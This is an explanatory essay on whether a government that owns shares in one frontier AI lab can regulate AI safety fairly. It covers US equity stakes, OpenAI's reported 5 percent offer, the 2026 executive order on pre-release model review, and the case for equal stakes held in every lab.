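# Can a government regulate frontier AI safety fairly while holding shares in one lab?

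## Who owns shares, who regulates, and what fair treatment means

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments test these companies' models for dangerous capabilities, buy the models for their own offices and armed forces, and rule on the companies' mergers. Some governments have also bought shares in AI companies or discussed doing so. A government that holds shares in one lab, the owned lab, gains when that lab does well. It also has powers over the rival labs, in which it holds no shares.

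No government has yet regulated a frontier lab for long while owning part of it, so most of the evidence on whether one could do so fairly comes from older industries, such as telecoms, cars, energy and banking. Some people think a government cannot fairly regulate the competitors of a company it partly owns. Others would give the state equal, non-voting stakes in every lab so that it has no reason to favor one. Some want the state to have votes and use them to make the labs safer. Others see little harm in ownership as long as the officials who manage the shares and the officials who regulate do not answer to each other.

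### Shares, votes and vetoes

An equity stake is part-ownership of a company. In the simplest case, a government with a 10 percent stake has a claim on a tenth of the company's profits and assets, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Depending on the terms, the government may also get a say in how the company is run. Unlike a lender, who is owed the same repayment as long as the borrower can pay, a shareholder gains or loses with the company's value. A regulator's decision that changes that value therefore also changes what the shares are worth.

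A stake is passive if the holder does not use votes or board seats to direct the company. A passive stake keeps the government out of the company's decisions but does not reduce the government's financial interest in the company.

A golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions, however small its holding. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the share gives the administration control over the steelmaker's business decisions but no direct financial stake.

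A government with a passive stake has a motive to favor the company but no direct role in running it. A golden share gives the government that role but pays no dividend. Neither arrangement changes the government's powers as a regulator, so a government that never votes its shares can still profit if its testers clear the model from the lab it partly owns quickly and a rival's slowly.

### What governments own

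The largest American holding is a passive stake in a chipmaker, not a lab. In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder, as Klaassen recounts in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). Much of the money came from grants that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking.

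Fortune (2026) reports the terms from Intel's securities filings. The Department of Commerce is the shareholder, with 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It has no board seat or information rights, and it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Intel delivered about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed, and the rest are in escrow until Intel reaches milestones under a Pentagon chip program. Presumably someone in the government has to judge whether Intel has reached them, and a favorable judgment increases the government's own holding.

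The government's stake in Intel, passive or not, is worth a great deal. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by early July 2026 since the government took its stake, amid a broad rally in chip stocks, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

More deals followed quickly. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) counted permanent, direct stakes in 12 private firms in February 2026. Around August, the Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* counted 31 deals by three federal agencies, and by November Klaassen put the portfolio at 40 companies. These counts are not strictly comparable, since some are of deals and others of companies, but the holdings clearly grew. Fortune valued the government's investments at about $27 billion in July.

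The companies are mostly in chips, critical minerals, nuclear energy, rocket motors and quantum computing. When there were 28, The Fulcrum's list included USA Rare Earth, the nuclear company Westinghouse, the quantum-computer makers PsiQuantum and Quantinuum, and a missile unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. None of these is a frontier lab.

Intel is still the nearest American analogy, because Commerce also decides which chips American companies may export. CSIS pointed to the conflict between the government's roles as an investor in Intel and as a regulator, through export controls, of firms across the industry. The government owns no shares in Nvidia or AMD, two of Intel's competitors, but it takes a portion of the revenue from their chip sales to China in exchange for permitting some of those sales. A regulator can therefore acquire a financial interest in its own decisions without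 owning shares.

The government's legal authority to buy more stakes is unsettled. The Cato Institute called the agencies' authority for the existing deals murky; the Commerce Department relied on the CHIPS Act for more than a dozen of them. Congress may provide clearer authority. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would create a Defense Equity Investment Account, from which the Pentagon could invest up to $500 million in private companies, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026).

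A government stake in a frontier lab is still only a proposal. In June 2026, President Trump told reporters that a public stake in the AI giants "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger stake the same week. On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of itself, worth $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were "very preliminary". Unlike the Intel purchase, a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No agreement had become public by early December 2026.

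France has gone further through its public investment bank, Bpifrance, which owns shares in Mistral, the Paris company that is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. Bpifrance was already an investor when it joined Mistral's September 2025 funding round, which raised €1.7 billion and valued the company at €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the round. The announcement does not give the size of Bpifrance's holding, so outsiders cannot work out from it how much the French state stands to gain when Mistral does well.

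Other governments have invested in American labs through state funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC among the investors in its September 2025 round. These governments have no part in American release decisions, so their conflict of interest is narrower and arises mainly when they buy AI services or set rules for their own markets.

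China is a closer case. In March 2025, funds owned or backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models. The national internet regulator must approve public chatbots before launch. The owners are cities and the regulator is a national agency, but they are all part of one party-state. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to back British AI companies. The unit began in the same government department as the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, but it is meant mainly to support young British firms, not the large American labs.

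### Who reviews and supervises AI models

The main American text is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things. They were to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefense, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". And they were to design a voluntary framework in which developers could

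- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

The 30 days run before the release to selected partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. The White House called off a signing ceremony on May 21 over worries about American competitiveness, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, and the final version shortened the window to 30 days.

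The order also bars anyone from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On paper, then, an American lab may release a model without anyone's permission. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, stressed that companies can choose when and how to take part, but added that a developer that declines could face criticism if its model later harms national security. Taft thought participation might become an industry norm and the classified benchmark might inform future procurement standards, which would give a lab that wants government contracts a strong reason to volunteer.

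The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, in consultation with other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) remarked that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which is a large buyer of AI and the largest shareholder in the rare-earth company MP Materials, with 15 percent. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not, as Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

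By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and could not tell which models it covered. This secrecy matters for the ownership question because, if outsiders know neither the threshold nor the procedure, they cannot check whether two labs with similar models got similar treatment. The order also creates no right that a lab could enforce in court.

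The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, does much of the hands-on testing. In spring 2026 the institute announced a task force under CAISI, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), with members from several departments. It looks for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to hand over models with few or no guardrails, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The government did not disclose the details of the agreements or the benchmarks the task force would use.

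CAISI evaluates models but cannot itself approve or forbid a release. Its independence is in some doubt. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story gives the body's full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

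The Commerce Department already holds shares in Intel, administers export controls, and houses the testers of frontier models. If it also held shares in OpenAI, one cabinet secretary would run a department that had both those shares and the test results of OpenAI's rivals.

The European Union has a more conventional regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's 2024 AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. They do not need the AI Office's approval before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

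France holds shares in Mistral through Bpifrance, while the Commission runs the AI Office. France took part in the negotiations over the Act as a member state, but the shareholder and the supervisor are still more separate than they are inside the Department of Commerce.

### Four decisions that ownership could bend

Release review is government testing of a model before release, whether voluntary or required. A licensing system also bars the developer from releasing a model without permission. American law describes release review, but practice has drifted toward licensing. Tom's Hardware reported that the US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, days before news of the company's 5 percent offer. Axios wrote at the time that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

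Anthropic faced something similar before the June order. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, it had shared Claude Mythos Preview with 50 organizations, and the White House opposed its plan to add another 70. The model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Competitors release new models every few months, so a lab can lose customers if it is delayed by a few weeks, and a shareholder in one of those competitors would gain from the delay.

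Merger review is the power to block or change deals that would reduce competition. In AI, the hard cases are often partnerships and large minority investments rather than outright purchases. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before deciding, in March 2025, that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under British merger rules. The decision depended largely on how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI and whether that influence had changed. If the British government had owned part of OpenAI or a competitor, each of those judgments would have affected the value of its shares.

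Governments also choose whose models to buy. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to limit military use of its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the White House responded by banning military use of Claude. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June. The Pentagon said it did this to avoid depending on one provider. A purchasing decision like this is harder to challenge than a fine, because a buyer usually has several respectable reasons to switch, any of which is enough to justify the decision.

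Safety enforcement covers the investigations, fines, restrictions and withdrawal orders a government uses when it thinks a lab's model or conduct is dangerous. It includes the AI Office's new powers. The nearest American example among these disputes is the export control that the administration put on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Fortune reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the control. The example is imperfect because export controls are also an instrument of foreign policy, but they can close part of a lab's market, much as an order to withdraw a model would.

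### Fair treatment and three kinds of bias

Fair treatment means that no lab gains or loses an advantage because of who owns it, a principle competition lawyers call competitive neutrality. Outcomes can still differ, since a model that helps an amateur build a weapon should wait longer for release than one that doesn't. One way to test for bias is to imagine that the government's shares moved from one lab to another while the models and the companies' conduct stayed the same. If the regulator's decisions would change, ownership is biasing them.

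A government could fail this test by being lenient toward the lab it holds shares in, for instance by clearing a model that its testers would have held back had it come from any other lab. It could also fail by being harsh toward rivals, with longer reviews, more investigations or fewer contracts than their conduct warrants. The test does not cover a bias toward weak rules for the whole industry. A government that wants its shares to rise may go easy on every lab, and the public would then have reason to complain even though the rival labs would not.

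Suppose the owned lab's models clear review in 16 days on average and a comparable rival's in 30. The gap is suspicious, but it does not show whether the regulator is being lenient with the owned lab or harsh with the rival. Only a baseline can show that, either from the years before the government bought its shares or from a similar country that owns no lab. If every lab waited 30 days before the purchase, the owned lab now needs a stricter examiner, and if every lab waited 16, the rival needs a quicker one.

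Leniency is also hard to measure because the regulator often keeps the only record of misconduct. A state-owned company may have few recorded violations because it behaves well or because inspectors ignore violations. To tell which, researchers need a measure of conduct that the regulator does not control, such as accident counts, pollution readings or, for AI, incidents that outsiders discover.

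Harsh treatment of a rival lab is hard to attribute to government shareholding because governments have other reasons to punish companies. They may do so for political reasons, for disobedience or out of real concern about safety, and all of these may apply at once. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work while the US government had no known stake in any frontier lab, so ownership cannot have been the cause. If the government then bought shares in OpenAI, a study that covered only the period after the purchase and blamed the shares for Anthropic's troubles would be wrong. It would have to show that the government treated rivals worse after the purchase than before, and by more than a dispute like Anthropic's would explain.

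If a country's rules are equally weak for every lab, comparing its labs won't reveal the weakness. If both companies in the example clear review in five days, the comparison will show only that they were treated equally. The evidence has to come from comparing countries, or from comparing one country's rules before and after it became an owner. Even then, the causation can run backward, since a government may have wanted to promote an industry and regulate it lightly before buying shares in it.

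## The case that a shareholder cannot regulate fairly

The people who object to government shares in AI labs disagree about most other technology policy. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, usually wants stricter rules for technology companies. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy for the group, objected that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Safety rules can make a lab less valuable, and Purser did not want the government to be lenient on safety to protect its investment.

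Writers at the Cato Institute, which usually wants fewer rules, have much the same worry. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) feared that a regulator would hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of a company the government had backed, and that purchasing officials would favor that company's products. They also thought a president might push the company toward political goals and justify this as protecting the public's money.

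Axios wrote that if the administration accepted OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake, the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. An essay in Tech Policy Press raised the same concern about antitrust and product liability. It concluded that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without clear firewalls between those roles. That conclusion leaves open whether such firewalls would be enough.

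David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, also warned against federal stakes in the top AI companies, as Ma (2026) reported. He was partly concerned about what Democrats might do with the shares once they were in power, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. A stake can outlast the administration that accepts it, so trusting the current officials does little to answer the objection.

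OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer, including OpenAI, to give a 5 percent stake to a common fund, as Tom's Hardware noted. But a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration. If OpenAI signed and its rivals refused, the government would be regulating all the labs while holding shares in only one.

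### What a stake in one lab does to a decision

Let d be a decision, such as whether to hold a model back for another month. A government that owns shares might judge the decision by

G(d) = S(d) + w × Σ sᵢ × Vᵢ(d)

where

- S(d) is the decision's value to the public in dollars, including any harm it prevents but leaving out gains and losses on the government's shares;
- sᵢ is the fraction of lab i that the government owns;
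- Vᵢ(d) is what lab i is worth after the decision;
- w is the weight officials give to the holding.

Σ stands for a sum over all the labs. If w is 0, officials ignore the shares. If w is 1, they value a dollar gained on the shares as much as a dollar of benefit to the public.

The 5 percent stake in OpenAI on offer was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, so the government would gain or lose $426 million for each 1 percent change in that valuation. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a higher valuation in November. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion and a 1 percent change would be worth $625 million. The examples below use the March figure.

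Suppose the government owns 5 percent of OpenAI and is considering another month of tests for a model that Anthropic is ready to release. The delay would send some of Anthropic's customers to OpenAI and raise OpenAI's value by $10 billion, so the government would gain $500 million. Anthropic's shareholders might lose more than $10 billion, since other customers would go to Google or wait, but the government owns no Anthropic shares.

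The $10 billion is an assumption, though not a wild one, because a single release can matter a great deal to a lab. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue about 20 percent below its internal expectations, at least partly because one model was poorly received.

Now suppose the extra month would leave the public $200 million worse off, because the tests would find little and hospitals and software companies would get a useful tool late. A regulator with no shares clears the model. For a regulator with shares in OpenAI, the delay changes G by −$200 million + w × $500 million, which is positive when w is above 0.4. An official who values a dollar gained on the government's shares at 30 cents of public benefit still clears the model, but one who values it at 50 cents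 delays it.

The same arithmetic applies to the lab the government partly owns. If testers find a fault in an OpenAI model, and fixing it would delay the release and cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, the government loses $852 million by insisting on the fix. With w at 0.5, it insists only if the fix is worth more than $426 million to the public.

Officials could give the shares a high weight and still believe they were serving the public, because the shares are public property and a gain on them can pay for schools or reduce the debt. They would be mistaken, because in the Anthropic example most of the gain comes from other investors. Anthropic's shareholders, many of whom are also taxpayers, have lost at least as much as OpenAI's shareholders have gained. A part-owner can describe this transfer, which a neutral regulator would ignore, as good stewardship.

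The shares change a decision only when the public interest is fairly evenly balanced. If the extra month of tests would cost the public $5 billion, a $500 million gain would not justify it at any w up to 1. If a model would plainly help someone cause a disaster, S is so large that no plausible holding could outweigh it. So owning 5 percent of the developer would not be enough to make the government approve an obviously dangerous model.

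But release decisions are often close, or at least nobody can show that they aren't. Testers may honestly disagree about whether another month of looking for cyberattack skills would save the public $2 billion or cost it $2 billion. An official could defend either answer, and the government's shares give it a reason to choose the one that helps the same lab every time. This seems the most troubling version of the objection, since it requires no corrupt official and no decision that anyone could prove wrong. Each decision would look reasonable to a rival, even though too many of them went against it.

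Owning shares in one lab can give a government a reason to favor strict rules as well as weak ones. A rule that costs every lab money reduces the value of the government's shares, but a rule that costs newcomers more than it costs OpenAI can increase it. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warned in *AI* that companies could use the government's position on their boards to lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. A strict licensing system with expensive tests might do that while appearing to improve safety.

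A shareholder also has some reason to want its lab to be careful. If an OpenAI model caused a serious accident, the government's shares would lose value. That reason is weaker than the public's, because the shares would lose value only from harm that reaches the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new restrictions. The owners of a lab worth $852 billion can lose at most that amount, and the harm to everyone else could be much larger.

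### The state already takes a share of profits

Governments already have a claim on company profits through corporate tax, and few people say this makes them unfit to regulate. The US federal tax on corporate profits is 21 percent, which in principle gives the government a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than a 5 percent stake would. If a claim on profits were enough to corrupt regulators, corporate tax would already have corrupted them.

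Corporate tax gives the government no reason to favor one American lab over another, because it applies to all of them at the same rate. Suppose a delay eventually moves $10 billion of taxable profit from Anthropic to OpenAI. The Treasury collects $2.1 billion less from Anthropic and $2.1 billion more from OpenAI, so its total revenue stays the same. If the government held a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, however, it would gain from the shift. OpenAI would have $7.9 billion of the extra profit left after tax, and the government's share of that would be $395 million. Equal stakes in both labs would cancel out in roughly the way the tax does.

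The cancellation is imperfect because the labs do not all pay tax at the same time. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. American law lets companies set past losses against later profits. A government that cared only about next year's tax receipts would prefer the money to go to whichever lab made a profit first. The tax also gives Washington a reason to prefer American labs to foreign ones, from which it collects much less.

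The comparison counts more heavily against the claim that shares would lead to weak rules for the whole industry. The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* made that claim about the June executive order, arguing that equity would give the government an even stronger incentive to keep testing voluntary.

Suppose that mandatory tests would cost the labs $10 billion in taxable profit, $4 billion of it at OpenAI. The Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax. If the government also owned 5 percent of OpenAI, it would lose another $158 million, increasing its total loss by about 8 percent. So even without shares, the government would have most of the same financial motive to go easy on the industry. The stake matters much more when the government makes decisions that favor one lab over another.

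Officials also notice gains from shares sooner than gains from tax. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to Forlini, so any large tax payment is years away and will probably arrive under another president. The share price already reflects expectations about those later profits. No one in government gets much credit for the tax that one company pays, but the department that holds the shares and the politicians who negotiated the deal can take credit for the shares' gains.

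A tax can share the gains from AI with the public without giving the government a reason to favor one lab. Axios reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, replied to the OpenAI proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." The ideas Axios listed included taking a share of the labs' pre-tax income and taxing tokens, the units of text by which labs usually charge for their models. A tax on pre-tax income could raise money as soon as a lab became profitable, if the law did not let labs deduct their earlier losses.

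### How the interest could reach the people who decide

Government decisions are made by individual officials, and a tester at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, gets no dividend from OpenAI and earns the same salary whether the company's value doubles or halves. Many testers care about their work and would resent being told to favor a company. For them, w may be very close to 0, so anyone who makes the objection has to explain how the state's interest would give these officials a reason to act differently.

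A stake could influence the testers most directly through their political superiors. Altman is understood to have raised the idea of a 5 percent government stake with President Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Tom's Hardware. If Lutnick's department held shares in OpenAI, he could help the company without falsifying any of CAISI's test results, by deciding which model the testers examine first or how much evidence they need before they ask for another month.

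Appointments influence regulation more slowly. A minister can choose a head of testing who sincerely believes that long reviews do more harm than good, and who can then run the agency without ever receiving an improper instruction. This would favor weak rules in general more than the owned lab in particular, unless the appointee also came from that lab or thought especially well of it. Junior staff would presumably notice what kind of person gets promoted.

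Whether shares affect an agency's budget depends on where the law sends the money from them. If dividends go into the government's general account, a department with shares in OpenAI gains nothing it can spend. If the department may keep the proceeds, a fall in OpenAI's value could mean fewer grants or fewer staff. Congress would have to settle this for any OpenAI stake, and its choice might affect the regulator's behavior more than whether the stake is 4 or 5 percent.

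Some of the proposals would give voters a financial interest too. Officials discussed using the returns to pay a dividend to every American household, according to NOTUS. Axios mentioned putting the shares into Trump accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A politician who supported a tough order against OpenAI would then have to answer to families whose accounts lost value.

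A public share price would make all of this more visible. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders learn its value mainly when it raises money, but it plans to list its shares in 2027. After that, anyone could see within minutes how much a regulator's announcement had cost shareholders. Forlini reported that Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent the day after its chief executive testified before a Senate committee, though bad news about OpenAI's revenue was also hurting AI stocks that day. At the November valuation, a fall of that size at OpenAI would cost a 5 percent owner $5 billion. Few heads of a testing agency would want to be publicly blamed for a loss that large.

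These routes are plausible, but they are not evidence that w is large. An agency with a strong professional culture might resist them, and an official anxious to look impartial might even be harder on the owned lab than on its rivals. Regulators' treatment of state-owned firms in older industries is a better guide to the size of w than guesses about motives.

The conflict can do harm even if officials ignore the shares, because rival labs cannot tell whether they do. Release review in the United States is voluntary, so Google and Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to give their unreleased models to a department that owned part of OpenAI, even if it promised confidentiality. Testers would then have less access to the models they most need to test.

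Customers and investors may also favor a lab that the government partly owns. The Cato Institute argued that private investors would want to back the companies the government had invested in, and the American Action Forum expected companies to consider the political benefits when they chose an AI supplier. The government's stake would then give the lab an advantage even if no official made a biased decision.

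### Small sums and political credit

The money is not much for the US government. The Cato Institute calculated that if the government sold its Intel shares for twice what it paid, the profit would cover about half a day of federal spending. Since the government paid $8.9 billion, that implies spending of roughly $18 billion a day. At that rate, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI at the March valuation would cover a little over two days of spending, and the $500 million gain from delaying Anthropic would cover about 40 minutes.

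The stake is not worth much to voters either. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the whole stake comes to a one-time sum of about $330 per household. A 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost each household $3.30.

For a single decision, though, the gain on the shares should be compared with the public interest at stake, not with the federal budget. A gain of $500 million is more than enough to tip a decision in which the public has $200 million at stake. Still, it's hard to believe that a president would interfere in a release review for a sum the federal government spends in 40 minutes. If the shares do influence politicians, it is probably more because of credit and blame than revenue.

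There is some evidence that politicians value the credit for gains on government shareholdings. NOTUS reported that the White House called the Intel deal a "direct windfall for American taxpayers", and Axios reported that Trump, citing the deal, said he "should be a stockbroker". Once the government owned Intel shares, the administration could present a rise in their price as its own achievement.

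The U.S. Steel golden share is a stronger example because it has no monetary value, which makes w × Σ sᵢ × Vᵢ zero. The company announced that it would pause steel production at its Granite City plant in Illinois but planned to keep paying the workers. According to the Cato Institute, the administration used its golden share, within months of getting it, to demand that production continue. The case shows that politicians will use ownership for reasons other than money. But the government had a right to direct U.S. Steel, so the case doesn't show whether politicians would also bend a safety review against a competitor.

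One way to repair the formula is to add a term P(d) for the political credit or blame a decision brings. Unlike the money, P does not shrink with the stake. A president who announced a 1 percent stake in OpenAI with enough publicity might care as much about the company's success as one who took 5 percent. P can also favor strictness, since voters would be angrier about a disaster at a lab their government partly owned.

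Political credit and blame probably matter most when the owned lab is failing. Politicians who have praised an investment do not want it to collapse, and the Cato Institute expected strong pressure on both parties to prop up a company the government partly owned. R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* raised the possibility of a taxpayer bailout if AI proved to be a bubble. OpenAI is not close to needing one. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it did run short, a big Pentagon contract could rescue it without being called a bailout, partly at the expense of the rival that lost the contract.

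The lab also has much more money at stake than the government. Giving away 5 percent costs OpenAI's other shareholders $42.6 billion at the March valuation. Because they keep only 95 percent of the company, they gain only if the gift raises its value by more than about 5.3 percent, or $45 billion. Public goodwill, quicker reviews or avoiding an antitrust case might provide some of that increase. AI companies could use public ownership to buy political indulgence, according to the essay in Tech Policy Press, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favor with the administration.

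The government's power over the labs also makes it hard to call such a gift voluntary. Huddleston and DeHaven pointed out that a company facing federal contracts, antitrust scrutiny and other approvals does not negotiate on ordinary market terms. OpenAI's offer came close to the GPT-5.6 delay, but the timing is weak evidence that the company made the offer to escape review, since according to NOTUS Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before the delay.

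## The case for equal, passive stakes in every lab

OpenAI first wrote about public ownership as a way to share wealth. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a set of proposals the company called "intentionally early and exploratory", included a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Gardels quotes the plan in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open how to finance it. Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain valuation should hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year.

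The Financial Times reported a simpler plan in July. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and perhaps other American developers would each donate 5 percent of their shares to a government fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Quartz (2026).

Alaskans created their fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, and the first money went in a year later, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, go into the fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Residents get a yearly dividend. The fund's value does not depend mainly on whichever companies pump the oil, whereas the AI fund's whole value would lie in companies the government regulates, unless it sold their shares and bought something else.

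Supporters mostly talk about wealth and popularity. Gardels points out that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all shares, so most people would gain little from a boom in AI stocks. According to Axios, Trump told reporters that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're gonna like it better". OpenAI may have had a more immediate reason, as the Financial Times, quoted in Big Technology's *The United States’ OpenAI Equity Stake, Meta The Neocloud, Karp’s Attack*, wrote that the company hoped to "clear political obstacles" by giving the administration a financial interest.

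The best argument for the plan may be that a government owning 5 percent of every lab would have much less reason to favor one of them. The reasons above have little to do with fair regulation.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic (2026) would rather put shares in people's own accounts. Its economic policy framework, published in June, calls for expanding Trump accounts beyond children, first to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. Equity in AI companies could help fund the accounts. Anthropic does not yet advocate AI sovereign wealth funds, but says they might become necessary if unemployment rose above its historical peaks.

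If citizens own the shares, the government holds none, and no department gains when a lab does well. This also answers Scott Stanford's complaint in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that every proposal leaves the equity with the government. Voters would still have a financial interest, though, and Anthropic does not ask every lab to contribute the same percentage. If only OpenAI contributed, millions of families would own shares in OpenAI and none in its rivals.

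In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, which would give officials more power over the labs than they have now. He asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Equal stakes would provide only part of that protection, since politicians can favor a lab for reasons other than money.

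### What equal stakes cancel

If the government owns the same fraction s of every lab, the part of the formula that covers its shares, w × Σ sᵢ × Vᵢ(d), becomes w × s × Σ Vᵢ(d), so only the labs' combined value matters. Suppose the government owns 5% of each lab, and an extra month of tests moves $10 billion in value from Anthropic to OpenAI. The government gains $500 million on its OpenAI shares and loses $500 million on its Anthropic shares, so it has no financial reason to prefer either outcome, however much weight officials give to the holding.

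The stakes have to be equal percentages of each lab, not equal dollar amounts. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A $42.6 billion holding in each lab would be 5 percent of OpenAI at its March valuation but only about 2.4 percent of Anthropic, so the government would gain about $257 million from the same delay.

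Small differences between the stakes matter less. If OpenAI issued new shares that made up a tenth of the enlarged company, the government's 5 percent stake would shrink to 4.5 percent. If it still held 5 percent of Anthropic, the government would then gain $50 million whenever $10 billion in value moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. That is a tenth of what it would gain or lose if it held 5 percent of only one of the two labs.

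A delay usually reduces the labs' total value as well as shifting value between them, because some customers switch to another lab while others wait or do without. Suppose a month's delay would cost either of two labs $10 billion. The first lab's model has close substitutes, so other labs gain $9 billion. The second lab has the only model that can do certain jobs, so most of its customers wait, and other labs gain $3 billion. A government with 5 percent of every lab loses $50 million by delaying the first model and $350 million by delaying the second. It therefore has a reason to go easier on the lab with the most advanced model, which is probably the model that most needs testing.

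Equal stakes also give the government an interest in higher prices. Its shares gain value when the labs stop undercutting each other, even though businesses and households then pay more for AI.

### Safety rules that cost every lab money

Equal stakes do worst with rules that apply to the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.6 trillion at the valuations above, so a safety rule that lowered both companies' value by 5 percent would cost their shareholders $130 billion. A government with 5 percent of each company would lose $6.5 billion, compared with $2.1 billion if it owned 5 percent of OpenAI alone. With w at 0.5, the government with equal stakes would adopt the rule only if it was worth more than $3.25 billion to the public, while the government with shares only in OpenAI would require a little over $1 billion. Shares in Google and Meta would raise the threshold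 for equal stakes further.

The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* said the government would have a perverse incentive to stop the whole sector from losing value. Prospect suspected the fund might serve mainly to protect the labs from stricter rules, and might even amount to a bribe.

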